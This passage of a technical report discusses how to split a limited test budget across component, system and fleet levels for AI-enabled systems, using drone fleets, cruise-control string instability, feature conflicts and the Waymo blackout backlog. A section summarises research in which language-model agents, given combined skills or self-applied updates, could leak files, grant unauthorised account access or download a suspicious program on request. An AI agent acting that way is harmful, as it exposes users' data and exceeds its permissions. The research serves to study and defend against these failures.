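# Testing AI-enabled systems of systems at several levels of composition on a limited budget

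## The systems, their levels and the testing problem

An AI-enabled cyber-physical system is a machine whose software, including at least one learned model, senses and acts on the physical world. Automated cars and camera-guided drones are examples. A learned model is a program that developers fit to many examples instead of writing out its rules, such as the software that picks out a pedestrian in a camera image. In *Towards Comprehensive Legislative Requirements for Cyber Physical Systems Testing*, Nguyen, Knockaert and colleagues (2024) trace the name "cyber-physical system" to a 2006 workshop of the US National Science Foundation, though they count the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer as an early example. In the scheme they adopt, a cyber-physical system has computing, feedback control, a network, and physical sensors and actuators in some environment, and it may also include people.

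Many of these machines work in groups. Developers can test the parts cheaply and often, but trials of the whole group cost far more, so they run few of them. Some failures, called interaction failures, appear only in the whole group, even though every part meets its own requirement. For example, two drones that each give way correctly may still block each other permanently. Developers with a fixed amount of test time and money therefore have to decide how to divide them between the parts and the whole.

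### An example fleet and its four levels

The example fleet, invented for the calculations, has twelve identical drones that inspect structures such as bridges. Each drone steers by camera. A shared scheduler, a program on a ground computer, assigns each drone a stretch of the structure and a time to fly it. The fleet has four levels of composition, and testers look for something different at each.

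| Level | In the example fleet | What a test might check |
|---|---|---|
| Component: the smallest part that testers test alone | Obstacle detector, brake controller | Does the detector find the cable in a stored image? |
| Subsystem: several components joined to do one job within a machine | Perception (camera, detector and tracking software) | Does perception report the cable's position in time while the camera moves? |
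| System: one complete machine that can operate alone | One drone | Does the drone stop short of the cable in a gusty wind? |
| Ensemble: several systems, each able to operate alone, working together | Twelve drones and the scheduler | Does the fleet cover the bridge without a collision when radio messages arrive late? |

The scheduler does not fit the table neatly. Testers can run it alone against simulated drones, as they would any component, but it is useful only at the ensemble level.

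### What counts as a system of systems

Engineers often call an ensemble a "system of systems", but the phrase is loose because a disk drive is a system, so any personal computer formally qualifies. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposes two criteria to narrow it. The members must be operationally independent, meaning that each could do useful work if someone took the whole apart. They must also be managerially independent, meaning that different owners acquire them separately and keep running them at least partly for their own purposes. Size and distance do not matter. An air defence network on a single warship can qualify, while one spread over hundreds of square miles does not if a single authority buys and commands all of it and removes whatever would let the elements work alone.

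Later accounts usually give a longer list. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, credits Maier with five characteristics, which it distinguishes from criteria. The additions are geographical distribution, evolutionary development (members join, leave and change on their own timetables) and emergent behaviour (behaviour that no member shows alone). For example, an air defence network can switch its radars on and off selectively to make each one harder to target, which a single radar cannot do.

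By this standard the example fleet is a marginal case. Each drone can fly a useful inspection alone, so the fleet has operational independence, but one owner buys, maintains and dispatches all twelve. At most the fleet is Maier's directed system of systems, in which members could act alone but normally serve a centrally managed purpose, and a strict reader would not call it a system of systems at all. "Ensemble" is the safer word because it requires only that each member can operate alone. Maier's other types are the collaborative system, where a central body exists but cannot compel anyone (the Internet), and the virtual system, which has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose (a national economy).

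The distinction matters for testing because the owner of a directed fleet can bring every drone to the test site and freeze its software during the trial. Nobody can do this for automated cars from several manufacturers on one road, and a manufacturer may change its cars' behaviour the week after the trial. Maier warns that builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will overestimate their control over it. They would presumably also overestimate how long their test results stay valid. Component tests exercise the interfaces between members least, yet Maier repeats an older rule of thumb that the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers in a design both lie there.

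### The V model and learned components

Systems engineers commonly plan design and testing together on a V-shaped diagram. They work down the left arm, breaking the requirement for the whole into requirements for systems, subsystems and components, and writing a test for each requirement as they go. They then work up the right arm, building the parts, joining them and running the tests in reverse order, starting with the components.

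The top requirement for the fleet might be that twelve drones inspect a bridge in one day without a collision. The engineers use it to derive the distance each drone must keep from obstacles, then the time within which perception must report an obstacle, then the detection rate the detector needs. Although they write the fleet trial first, they run it last. If they split the top requirement wrongly, every lower test can still pass, and they won't find the mistake until the fleet trial, which is the most expensive.

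*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) sets out the testing problem for ensembles of this kind and explains why the V model fits them badly. The model works when engineers can list all the requirements at the start, trace each one to particular parts, and count on the product's behaviour to stay the same after delivery, apart from deliberate repairs. All three conditions are doubtful in the paper's main example, a constellation of satellites. Nobody can list in advance what a capable adversary will do. Different groups of satellites may be able to accomplish the same task, so the requirement can't be traced to particular satellites. Software updates from the ground, or learning on board, can change a satellite's behaviour in orbit.

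Learned components add a further difficulty. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), testers can use ordinary software testing methods to carry results from component to system when people wrote the program's rules by hand. This is harder with learned models, because a small change in the input can change the output, the output depends in complex ways on the training data, and the model may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no plain interpretation. A detector that finds 99% of obstacles in a set of test images may not do so on other images, so an engineer who wants to use the figure one level up must ask whether a flying drone will see similar ones. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air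 Force, reports that testers have difficulty knowing which requirements to test even a standalone model against, and that this becomes harder once the model is part of a larger system.

It is less clear how much learning *during operation* matters. Lanus and colleagues give it a prominent place, but the National Academies observe that most current models do not learn in the field. Developers train them, deploy them and perhaps retrain them later, after which testers must repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. Most models are also deterministic, so the same image gives the same answer. The variation comes from sensor noise, lost data and changing surroundings. On this account, the owner of the example fleet should worry more about the next software release and about conditions missing from the training images than about drones learning in flight.

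Lanus and colleagues keep the V model until launch, because a satellite is hard to recall, and add two phases to it. In the "T" phase, testing continues during operation. In the "P" phase, engineers apply what they have learned to the deployed system and the next design.

### Scenario, oracle, fidelity and operational profile

A scenario is a description of the situation in which testers run a test, including its starting state and the behaviour of everything around the system. For example, a scenario could begin with "Drone 4 approaches a cable from the west at dusk while drone 5 crosses below it". A full description would add speeds, wind and the state of the radio link.

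A test oracle is the rule or procedure that decides whether a test passed. The detector's oracle can be very simple. A person marks the cable in the image, and a script compares the mark with the detector's output. An oracle for the whole fleet can be hard even to state. For example, if the drones finish an hour late because two of them waited out a gust, it may be unclear whether the fleet failed.

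Fidelity is how closely a test set-up reproduces the real system and its surroundings. A test on stored images has low fidelity to flight, while a test with twelve real drones at a real bridge has nearly full fidelity.

An operational profile describes how often each condition occurs in real use. Without one, testers cannot estimate the failure rate in service from the failure rate in tests. Suppose the detector misses 1% of obstacles in daylight and 10% at dusk. If the drones meet 5% of their obstacles at dusk, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If they meet 30% at dusk, the overall miss rate for the same detector is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.7%.

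### The framework of 2021

Lanus and colleagues describe a constellation of differently equipped satellites that report to a central controller and watch shipping over a wide area of ocean. When one vessel behaves oddly, the constellation must follow it without giving up the wider search. At the local scale, each satellite has sensors, actuators, ordinary control software and AI software. At the global scale, testers describe the constellation by the number, types and positions of the satellites, any damage to them, the links between them and the ground, and factors such as storms and hostile powers. Lanus and colleagues ask test planners to settle three considerations at every stage of the system's life.

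Tests differ partly by field of study, because each engineering discipline has its own methods. Testers probe a neural network by adding noise to its inputs. For software, they can measure how much of their own code their tests exercise, but they must treat purchased code as a closed box. For hardware, they use the statistical design of experiments. Some behaviour crosses all these fields. A satellite that learns to move when cloud blocks its sensor needs a single test of the sensor, the AI, the control software and the actuators together.

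Testing also follows a hierarchy, in which the system that testers integrate in one phase becomes a component in the next. For example, they may test a satellite as a complete system and then as part of a larger one. When a fault appears at the top level, testers may have to work back down level by level to find its source.

The last is test plan efficiency, which matters because the budget limits how many tests can be run. Testers choose factors (the things they vary) and settings for each, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If one drone in the example fleet has four factors with three settings each, say battery charge, position, lens condition and radio quality, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and a tester could run them all. Twelve drones have 81¹² combinations, or about 8 × 10²², and treating the identical drones as interchangeable still leaves roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. Testers can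 run far fewer tests by using a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of settings of any *t* factors appears at least once. They can also choose tests adaptively, using the results so far to decide which to run next.

The framework's central advice is therefore to run many tests at the lowest levels and few at the highest. A component has fewer possible inputs, its tests run quickly and often automatically, and a computer may be able to serve as the oracle. Finding a flaw at this level also spares testers a long search for it later. Higher up, each test has better fidelity but costs more, and it may be impossible even to define correct behaviour for the complete constellation.

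Lanus and colleagues recommend exhaustive testing of components, but tests of a learned component can be exhaustive only over combinations of the factors testers have listed. Testers cannot cover every image a camera might produce, and the Department of Defense considers traditional comprehensive testing infeasible for many AI components. Even if a component passes a hundred thousand tests, they may all miss the same fault.

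The paper outlines three test plans for the constellation. The first tests the central controller alone in simulation. Testers insert suspicious ships into historical traffic data, use a covering array to vary their type, size, location and country of origin, and then add adaptive tests where the results are most uncertain. The second tests one real satellite in a laboratory that feeds its sensors simulated inputs. Testers sort the scenarios from the simulation into low, medium and high according to how the AI performed in them, and use only a selection, crossed with weather and the presence of an adversary. The third puts human ground teams in charge of the deployed constellation. Because qualified controllers are scarce, each team works through several scenarios.

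These plans are hypothetical. Lanus and colleagues built a framework but did not validate it by experiment, and they say it needs to be tried on more cases. They also leave open whether low-level test results can predict mission success. If those results can, dense testing at the low levels is a good use of a limited budget. Otherwise, it mostly increases confidence in the parts.

### The four test areas of the US defence department

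The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the US defence department's office for data and AI, divides the work differently. CDAO (2024) published separate guidance for four areas:

- Model testing covers the learned model and its data, including bias, resilience and drift (the loss of performance as conditions change).
- Systems integration testing covers the model inside a larger system: functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability.
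- Human-systems integration testing asks whether people can understand the system, trust it to the right degree and do their jobs with it.
- Operational testing runs representative missions in a realistic environment and, in the words of CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), "against realistic adversaries".

Of these, only model testing matches a single one of the four levels of composition, the component. Systems integration spans several levels. CDAO refers to a model within a system in its slides and to the wider system of systems in its public announcement. Human-systems integration applies at every level where a person interacts with the machine. Operational testing is defined by realism rather than system size, so a single drone can undergo it. The Department of Defense accepts that the areas overlap and wants testing to include realistic mission conditions as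 early as possible.

This scheme covers interaction failures under more than one heading. Under systems integration, the Department of Defense warns that components which work alone may behave unexpectedly together, and advises testers to join them a few at a time. Under human-systems integration, it tells testers to set aside resources for free play, in which unplanned behaviour can arise from any of the people and machines involved. It reports that CDAO knows of no ready-made way to measure such emergence, which is what testers are looking for at the top level.

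According to the same guidebook, AI-enabled systems need more test resources than traditional ones because their behaviour changes often and they operate over a wider range of conditions, but many programmes lack the time, money or staff. Suppose the owner of the example fleet has tested at every level and has a little money left, enough for a night of detector runs on thousands of new images, a few flights by one drone, or a share of one more trial with all twelve. The detector runs would produce by far the most data, but if the detector is already well understood, they may hardly change the estimate of how often the fleet will fail. The fleet trial bears directly on that estimate but yields a single result. The owner has to decide which of these tests should get the next unit of budget.

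## Why parts that pass their tests can fail together

The detector runs would be the obvious purchase if safe parts always made a safe fleet. Sometimes they do. Safety carries over from the parts to the whole when three conditions hold:

- The assumptions behind each part's tests stay true in the assembly. If the detector passed its tests on sharp images, the drone has to supply it with sharp images.
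- The parts fail independently of one another, wherever the design relies on that.
- The requirement on the whole follows from the requirements on the parts. Suppose perception must report a cable within 0.2 seconds, and the brakes must stop the drone within 3 metres of the command. At 5 metres per second the drone travels 1 metre before it starts to brake, so it stops within 4 metres. Arithmetic establishes this without a flight test, provided both parts keep to their figures.

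Whether parts fail independently matters only for some designs. Suppose each of the twelve drones has a 0.1% chance of failing during an inspection, and the fleet needs all twelve. The chance that at least one fails cannot exceed 12 × 0.1% = 1.2%, however the failures are linked. Independence does matter when one part backs up another. If two detectors each miss 1% of cables and their misses are independent, both will miss the same cable only 0.01% of the time. If the same glare blinds both, they may both miss as many as 1% of cables, a hundred times as many.

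If all three conditions held for the example fleet, the interaction probability would be zero and the owner could spend almost the whole budget on testing the parts. Real systems violate these conditions in several ways.

### Feedback that amplifies

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the car ahead is too close. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) uses two definitions of stability. A line of cars is plant stable if it settles back to steady following when nothing outside disturbs it. It is string stable if a disturbance at the lead car has shrunk by the time it reaches the last car.

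A line of cars can be plant stable and still be string unstable. Suppose each follower magnifies a change of speed by a factor of 1.1. A dip of 1 m/s at the lead car becomes 1.1 m/s at the first follower, 1.21 m/s at the second and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 m/s at the tenth. Each car still returns to a steady speed, so each would pass a stability test on its own. A tester who watched only the first follower would see a dip 0.1 m/s deeper than the lead car's and probably wouldn't report it.

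Gunter and colleagues modelled each car's acceleration as

k₁ × (gap − η − t × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

Here t is the time gap that the controller tries to keep, and η is the gap at standstill. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. The full model also has a sensor delay. Without the delay, one can work out on paper when a follower magnifies a disturbance. Let the car ahead speed up and slow down slightly in a regular rhythm of angular frequency ω. The follower's speed then swings too, and the square of the ratio of its swing to the leader's is

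(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁t + k₂)²ω²)

This stays at or below 1 at every frequency only if k₁t² + 2k₂t is at least 2. For the commercial controllers, the sum is below 0.9 in all seven car models, at both the shortest and longest following-distance settings. For example, one full-size sedan at its shortest setting has fitted values of k₁ = 0.052, k₂ = 0.338 and t = 0.819, which give 0.59. Gunter and colleagues also found all fourteen cases unstable in a numerical analysis that included the delay.

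Those values came from road tests in which 2018 cars from two makers followed a lead car through planned speed changes. The team then tested one model in a real line of eight cars. An instrumented lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph, and seven identical cars followed with their cruise control at its shortest following distance. Each braked harder than the one in front. The 6 mph drop in speed grew to a 25 mph drop by the last car, an average factor of about 1.23 per follower. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which handed control back to the driver.

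The two-car tests predicted the instability but not its size. In a simulation based on those tests, the last car slowed only to about 34 mph and kept its cruise control on. Results also varied a lot between car models. In simulation, one model lost cruise control in any line of more than four cars, while another kept it in lines of up to fifteen.

*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) found the same instability in an electric luxury sedan, and quotes a study of three cars from 2003 that predicted substantial overshoots in speed. All of these cars are old now, and their makers may have changed the controllers. The results also do not show that cruise control makes traffic worse, because human drivers amplify disturbances too, and Gunter and colleagues did not compare them with cruise control.

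The derivation condition fails here because the requirement on the line of cars does not follow from the requirement on each car. Every car can follow the one ahead safely while the line still amplifies a disturbance, so no amount of extra testing for safe following will establish that the line does not amplify one.

### Functions with conflicting commands

Interaction failures also occur inside a single machine. An automated car has several driving functions, which engineers call features, and more than one of them can control the brake. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for conflicts between four features in software from IEE, an automotive company in Luxembourg: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. An integration component received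 the features' commands and determined what to send to the brake, throttle and steering.

Some conflicts are easy to settle. If cruise control orders the car to accelerate just as a pedestrian steps out, braking should take priority. Others are harder, such as when the car ahead speeds through a light that is turning red. Cruise control orders the car to follow and sign recognition orders it to stop, and the right choice depends on the car's speed, the distance to the car behind, the road and the weather. IEE's engineers had written two alternative sets of priority rules, so they had already dealt with the conflicts they knew about.

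The researchers ran both versions in a driving simulator. Each test set the starting positions and speeds of the car, a leading car and a pedestrian, along with the pedestrian's direction, the place of one traffic sign and one of ten levels of fog. A genetic algorithm chose the tests. It kept those closest to a target, combined and altered them, and tried again. It could measure closeness in three ways:

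- how near the test came to running a branch of the integration component that no test had yet run;
- how near the car came to breaking a safety requirement;
- how near one feature came to overriding another in a way that could break a requirement.

A failure counted only if the whole car broke a requirement and the feature responsible for that requirement met it when run alone in the same scenario. This excludes ordinary faults in one feature.

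Each method had twenty twelve-hour runs on each version. The search that used all three measures found an average of 5.9 failures in one version and 7.2 in the other. Without the measure of overriding, it found 2.1 and 2.8, and with branch coverage alone, 0.4 and 1.8. Yet every run of every method exercised all the branches of the integration component, so branch coverage, a common standard of thoroughness, did not distinguish the test sets that found many failures from those that found few.

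The team then showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, picked at random. The engineers agreed that the features' interaction had caused them, said they had not known of them, and worked out how to change the rules. This is decent evidence that the failures were real design faults, though the engineers reviewed only four and the tests used early models of the functions, made before the production software was written. The counts do not show how often the system would fail in use, because the search is designed to find failures and does not account for how often each situation occurs in operation.

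A later paper, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and Nejati, 2020), presents a method for repairing such failures automatically. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) moves the search up a level of composition. Common methods test one automated car among scripted traffic, whereas the paper's method, EVITA, searches for scenarios in which several automated cars affect one another, while keeping the scenarios as simple as possible.

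In 1986, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed axioms for judging whether a set of tests is adequate. Under her anticomposition axiom, tests can be adequate for each of two programs and still be inadequate for the two run in sequence. The failure of branch coverage illustrates this. Suppose the drone's detector has one branch for daylight and one for dusk, and its brake controller has one for gentle braking and one for hard braking. One test runs daylight with gentle braking, and another runs dusk with hard braking. Together they exercise every branch of both parts, but only two of the four combinations. If the detector reports cables slightly late at dusk, and gentle braking needs an early report, both tests pass and the drone still hits a cable when it brakes gently at dusk.

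Under Weyuker's companion axiom, tests that are adequate for the whole may be inadequate for a part. For example, a trial of the whole fleet may never expose the detector to a thin wire against a bright sky. So the anticomposition axiom is no reason to replace component tests with fleet trials.

### Shared resources and common causes

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. Waymo suspended the service, had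 the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

The trouble took hours to develop. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout, before requests piled up in the evening. On this account, no single part had to malfunction. The cars were designed to ask staff when unsure, and staff could answer each request properly in turn. But the design relied on prompt answers, which staff could give only if requests arrived more or less independently.

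The example fleet shows how badly that assumption can mislead. Suppose one operator handles the drones' requests, each request takes a minute, and each drone sends about one an hour. There is usually no queue. If the requests were independent, the chance of all twelve drones sending one in the same given minute would be (1/60)¹², or less than one in 10²¹. But if a radio mast on the bridge fails, every drone loses its position fix and sends a request at the same moment. The last drone then waits twelve minutes for an answer, and it may have ten minutes of battery left.

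Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to assist its entire fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*). At the time of the outage, the fleet had more than 2,500 cars (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026), or roughly 36 per person. Using Waymo's data, the city counted nearly 1,600 stops that lasted at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Dividing these stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because the stops include those of any kind, while the crossings are signals that a car got through.

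The same surge in remote requests also slowed the recovery. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. Waymo also attributed those delays to the surge, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Some stalled robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may then have to free specific cars in a specific order, which is hard if the remote system treats every car as independent.

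People disagree about the cause. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the station that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. Waymo emphasises the backlog. The two explanations need different tests. A tester can study a lost connection with one car on a closed track, but a backlog appears only with many cars and a realistic number of staff. The tester could simulate the backlog quite cheaply, since a queue model needs no real cars.

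Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. If so, the rule stopped working because the fleet and the outage were larger, although no one had changed it. Waymo has since begun to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer quoted by Cyprus Mail, wants regulators to demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake, which would affect the cars, the network and the staff at the same time. Within months, Waymo cars failed together again from a different shared cause. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours.

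### Abilities that are harmless apart

Two parts that are harmless alone can do harm together if each supplies a capability the other lacks. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that this is possible with an example of only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that anything with both u₁ and u₂ also gains f. If one part has only u₁ and another has only u₂, neither can gain f until they are combined.

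1. An agent with only u₁ cannot use the rule, because it lacks u₂. It never reaches f, so it is safe.
2. An agent with only u₂ is safe for the same reason.
3. Together they have both u₁ and u₂. The rule applies and they reach f.

Combining safe agents can be unsafe only because some rules need more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, anything the pair could reach would already be within reach of at least one of its members.

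Spera admits that the example is deliberately minimal and that the phenomenon is not new, since security researchers have long known that combined permissions can give an attacker more than any one of them. The paper's broader claim is that architectures which check components one by one have no formal guarantee of safety as a whole. That is right where rules of this kind may exist, but it does not mean that nobody can check the combination. Given a full list of rules, Spera's own algorithm quickly computes everything that a set of capabilities can reach. The paper also claims that it is intractable in general to decide whether a given set is minimally unsafe, meaning unsafe but safe again if it loses any one member. This looks mistaken, because one could run the fast algorithm on the whole set and then again without each member in turn. The real obstacles are the number of possible sets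 and the difficulty of writing down all the rules. (A provisional patent covers the paper's methods.)

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, call Spera's theorem an existence proof and set out to measure how common such combinations are. They studied software agents and the "skills" that users install to extend them. In these agents, a language model decides on actions and carries them out. If one skill reads files and another sends data over the network, an agent with both could leak private files.

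Researchers collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities. Of these skills, 651 contained no forbidden combination by themselves, which makes 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs, but it matches patterns in text and code, so it raises many false alarms. A person reviewed 200 flagged cases with the help of two language models, and an estimated 18.2% of the flags were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Because one pair can receive several flags, this implies that at most about 6.8% of all pairs are risky, far fewer than the scanner flagged.

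Even a real risk may never lead to harm. In a small set of trials, users asked agents to download and run a suspicious program. One language model attempted at least the download in all 39 trials, another stopped after downloading, and a third refused. In a control experiment, the agents complied most often with no skills installed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model determines whether an agent does what its skills make possible.

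In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the actual behaviour of agents that update their own memory, instructions and tools, looking for updates that were safe alone but unsafe together. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to those the group may open. Bob gains access to the account only when both updates are applied. They counted a pair of updates as eligible only if the agent was safe beforehand and remained safe and useful after either update alone. For triples, every pair within the triple also had to pass.

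| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Pairs that failed | Eligible triples | Triples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The failures in triples are more worrying for a tester, because checking every pair would have missed all 18. Checking every combination soon becomes expensive, since twenty updates make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The failure rates differ about tenfold between the two larger benchmarks, and the highest rate is based on two failures out of eleven, so these results don't give a typical rate.

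All three papers concern software agents. Spera shows that harmful combinations can exist, and the other two show how often they occurred in particular collections of skills and updates. None gives a failure rate for drones or cars, so using 14% or 1.5% as the example fleet's interaction probability would be a mistake. Harmful combinations could still occur in the fleet. For example, the scheduler could leak the drones' stored photographs if one update let it read them and another let it email reports to outside addresses.

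### How far good architecture helps

Engineers can reply that these are design faults, and that a good architecture removes whole classes of interaction before anyone tests for them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes explicit interfaces between the parts, contracts that state what each part assumes and should deliver, and a runtime safety layer. In that layer, a monitor switches from the learned controller to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger. The paper is a research agenda, not an experiment, so readers have to judge the engineers' reply by the cases above.

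In theory, a line of cars using cruise control cannot amplify a small disturbance, whatever its length and order, if no follower ever responds with a larger swing in speed than the car ahead, at any frequency. Engineers can check this requirement with two cars. Getting every manufacturer to adopt it is harder, and for cars on a public road that is more a problem of regulation than of testing.

Isolation also protects against harmful combinations of abilities. If the skill that reads files can never pass data to the skill that sends it, the dangerous rule does not apply. Wang and colleagues recommend isolating skills and checking the whole set whenever a user installs a new one. However, people often install two skills so that they will work together, and isolation can prevent this.

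Priority rules have done less well. Both versions of IEE's software already had them, and the search still found several failures in each. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues regard such rules as a complement to testing, since testers still have to check whether the rules work in fog or with another car close behind.

The San Francisco case is the hardest for the architectural reply to answer, because the cars' caution was part of the problem. A car that stops and asks for help when unsure behaves much like the safety layer that Zheng and colleagues recommend. This may be right for one car on an empty street, but hundreds of cars doing it at once can block fire engines. A fallback that is safe for one machine is not necessarily safe for the whole system, so engineers who add one need to ask what happens when every machine uses it at once.

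The owner of the example fleet could have the scheduler divide the airspace around the bridge into blocks and never allow two drones into the same block. Drones that stay in their blocks cannot collide, however their detectors and brakes interact, so the owner can remove a very large number of combinations from the test plan. But all the drones now depend on the scheduler. If a radio message arrives late, the scheduler may give drone 5 a block that drone 4 has not yet left. The owner still has to test this much narrower interaction, and can test most of it by running the real scheduler against simulated drones with delayed messages.

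## Turning a requirement on the whole into requirements on the parts

Before the owner tests the scheduler with delayed messages, someone has to work out how much delay is too much. Suppose the scheduler orders drone 4 out of a block, waits 12 seconds and then gives the block to drone 5. If drone 4 needs up to 10 seconds to leave, the order must reach it within 2 seconds. The fleet's safety requirement that no two drones ever share a block therefore leads to a requirement on the radio link, which a tester can check on a bench.

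Test planning starts with deriving such claims for every part, until the claims together imply that the whole meets its requirement. This task belongs to the left arm of the V model. Each claim gives testers something to measure and a limit to compare it with.

### Interface contracts

An interface contract states what a part assumes about its inputs (A) and what it guarantees about its outputs (G). Under the standard definition, which Graebener, Badithela and Murray (2022) use in *Towards Better Test Coverage*, a part satisfies the contract (A, G) if it never violates G while A holds. When A does not hold, the part can do anything without violating the contract. For example, if the contract for a car's brakes assumes a dry road, brakes that fail on ice do not violate it.

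Assume-guarantee reasoning combines contracts into a conclusion about the whole system. For a system with two parts, M₁ and M₂, and a safety requirement P, the simplest version goes as follows.

1. Show that M₁ satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption A.
2. Show that M₂ always satisfies A.
3. Conclude that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

In the fleet, M₁ is the scheduler and the drones, M₂ is the radio link, and A is "every order arrives within 2 seconds". Engineers can reach the conclusion without running M₁ and M₂ together. The hard part is finding A. *Assume-Guarantee Testing* (Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu) notes that A must be strong enough for M₁ to satisfy P and still describe M₂'s actual behavior. If the engineers assumed that orders arrive within a hundredth of a second, they could easily prove the fleet safe, but they might never find a radio that met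 the assumption.

### The stopping-distance example

A vehicle travels at 20 m/s, detects obstacles at 60 m, reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². It must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The distance it needs is

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

so it stops with 16.7 m to spare. Later the developers add another function, say video recording, to the computer that runs the detector. When both are busy, the reaction takes 1.5 s. The vehicle now needs 30 + 33.3 = 63.3 m and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The detector still finds obstacles at 60 m and the brakes still deliver 6 m/s², so each would pass any test of its own requirement.

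The engineers left out the last line of this table, a contract limiting the time t between detecting and braking. By the same formula, the vehicle stops in time if 20 × t + 33.3 is at most 60, so t can be at most 1.33 s.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Speed controller | Correct speed reading | Speed of at most 20 m/s |
| Detector | Clear view | Finds any obstacle within 60 m |
| Brakes | Dry road, command received | Braking of at least 6 m/s² |
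| Shared computer (missing) | Other functions stay within their share of computing time | Brake command arrives within 1.33 s of the obstacle coming into range |

Contract theory has a general form of this calculation, called the quotient. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (2022) defines it as the least restrictive contract for the missing part that still lets the whole meet its own contract. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, developed software that automatically checks contracts made up of linear constraints, and used it in a simulation example to prove a safety requirement for two automated vehicles.

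The new line makes an assumption about the other functions, so the video recorder now needs a contract that limits its computing time. Engineers can find gaps like this on paper by checking which part, or which limit on where the vehicle may operate, guarantees each assumption.

They also have to track the margin, because two teams can't both use all of it. The vehicle would still stop in time with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of only 4 m/s², or with a reaction time of 1.33 s and braking of 6 m/s². But if one team relaxes the braking and another relaxes the computer's reaction time, each relying on the other's original figure, the vehicle needs 26.7 + 50 = 76.7 m to stop, which is too far.

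Once the requirement is written down, testers can check it cheaply by running every function on the computer at full load and timing the brake command, instead of driving at obstacles until the recorder happens to be busy. They still need some real stops from 20 m/s, if only because the formula ignores the time the brakes take to build up force.

### When two parts rely on each other

In the three steps above, M₁ relies on M₂, but M₂ does not rely on M₁. Suppose instead that each part relies on the other. The camera's images blur above 20 m/s, so the detector is reliable only up to that speed, and the speed controller uses the detector's readings and holds the speed to 20 m/s only while they are correct. The two contracts would not then guarantee a safe speed or correct readings, because it is circular to argue that the detector works because the speed is low and that the speed is low because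 the detector works. The vehicle could be travelling at 25 m/s with blurred images and wrong readings, and neither part would have broken its contract.

The argument becomes sound if the engineers put it in order of time:

1. The vehicle starts below 20 m/s with a correct reading.
2. At each later step, each part keeps its guarantee if the other kept its own at all *earlier* steps.
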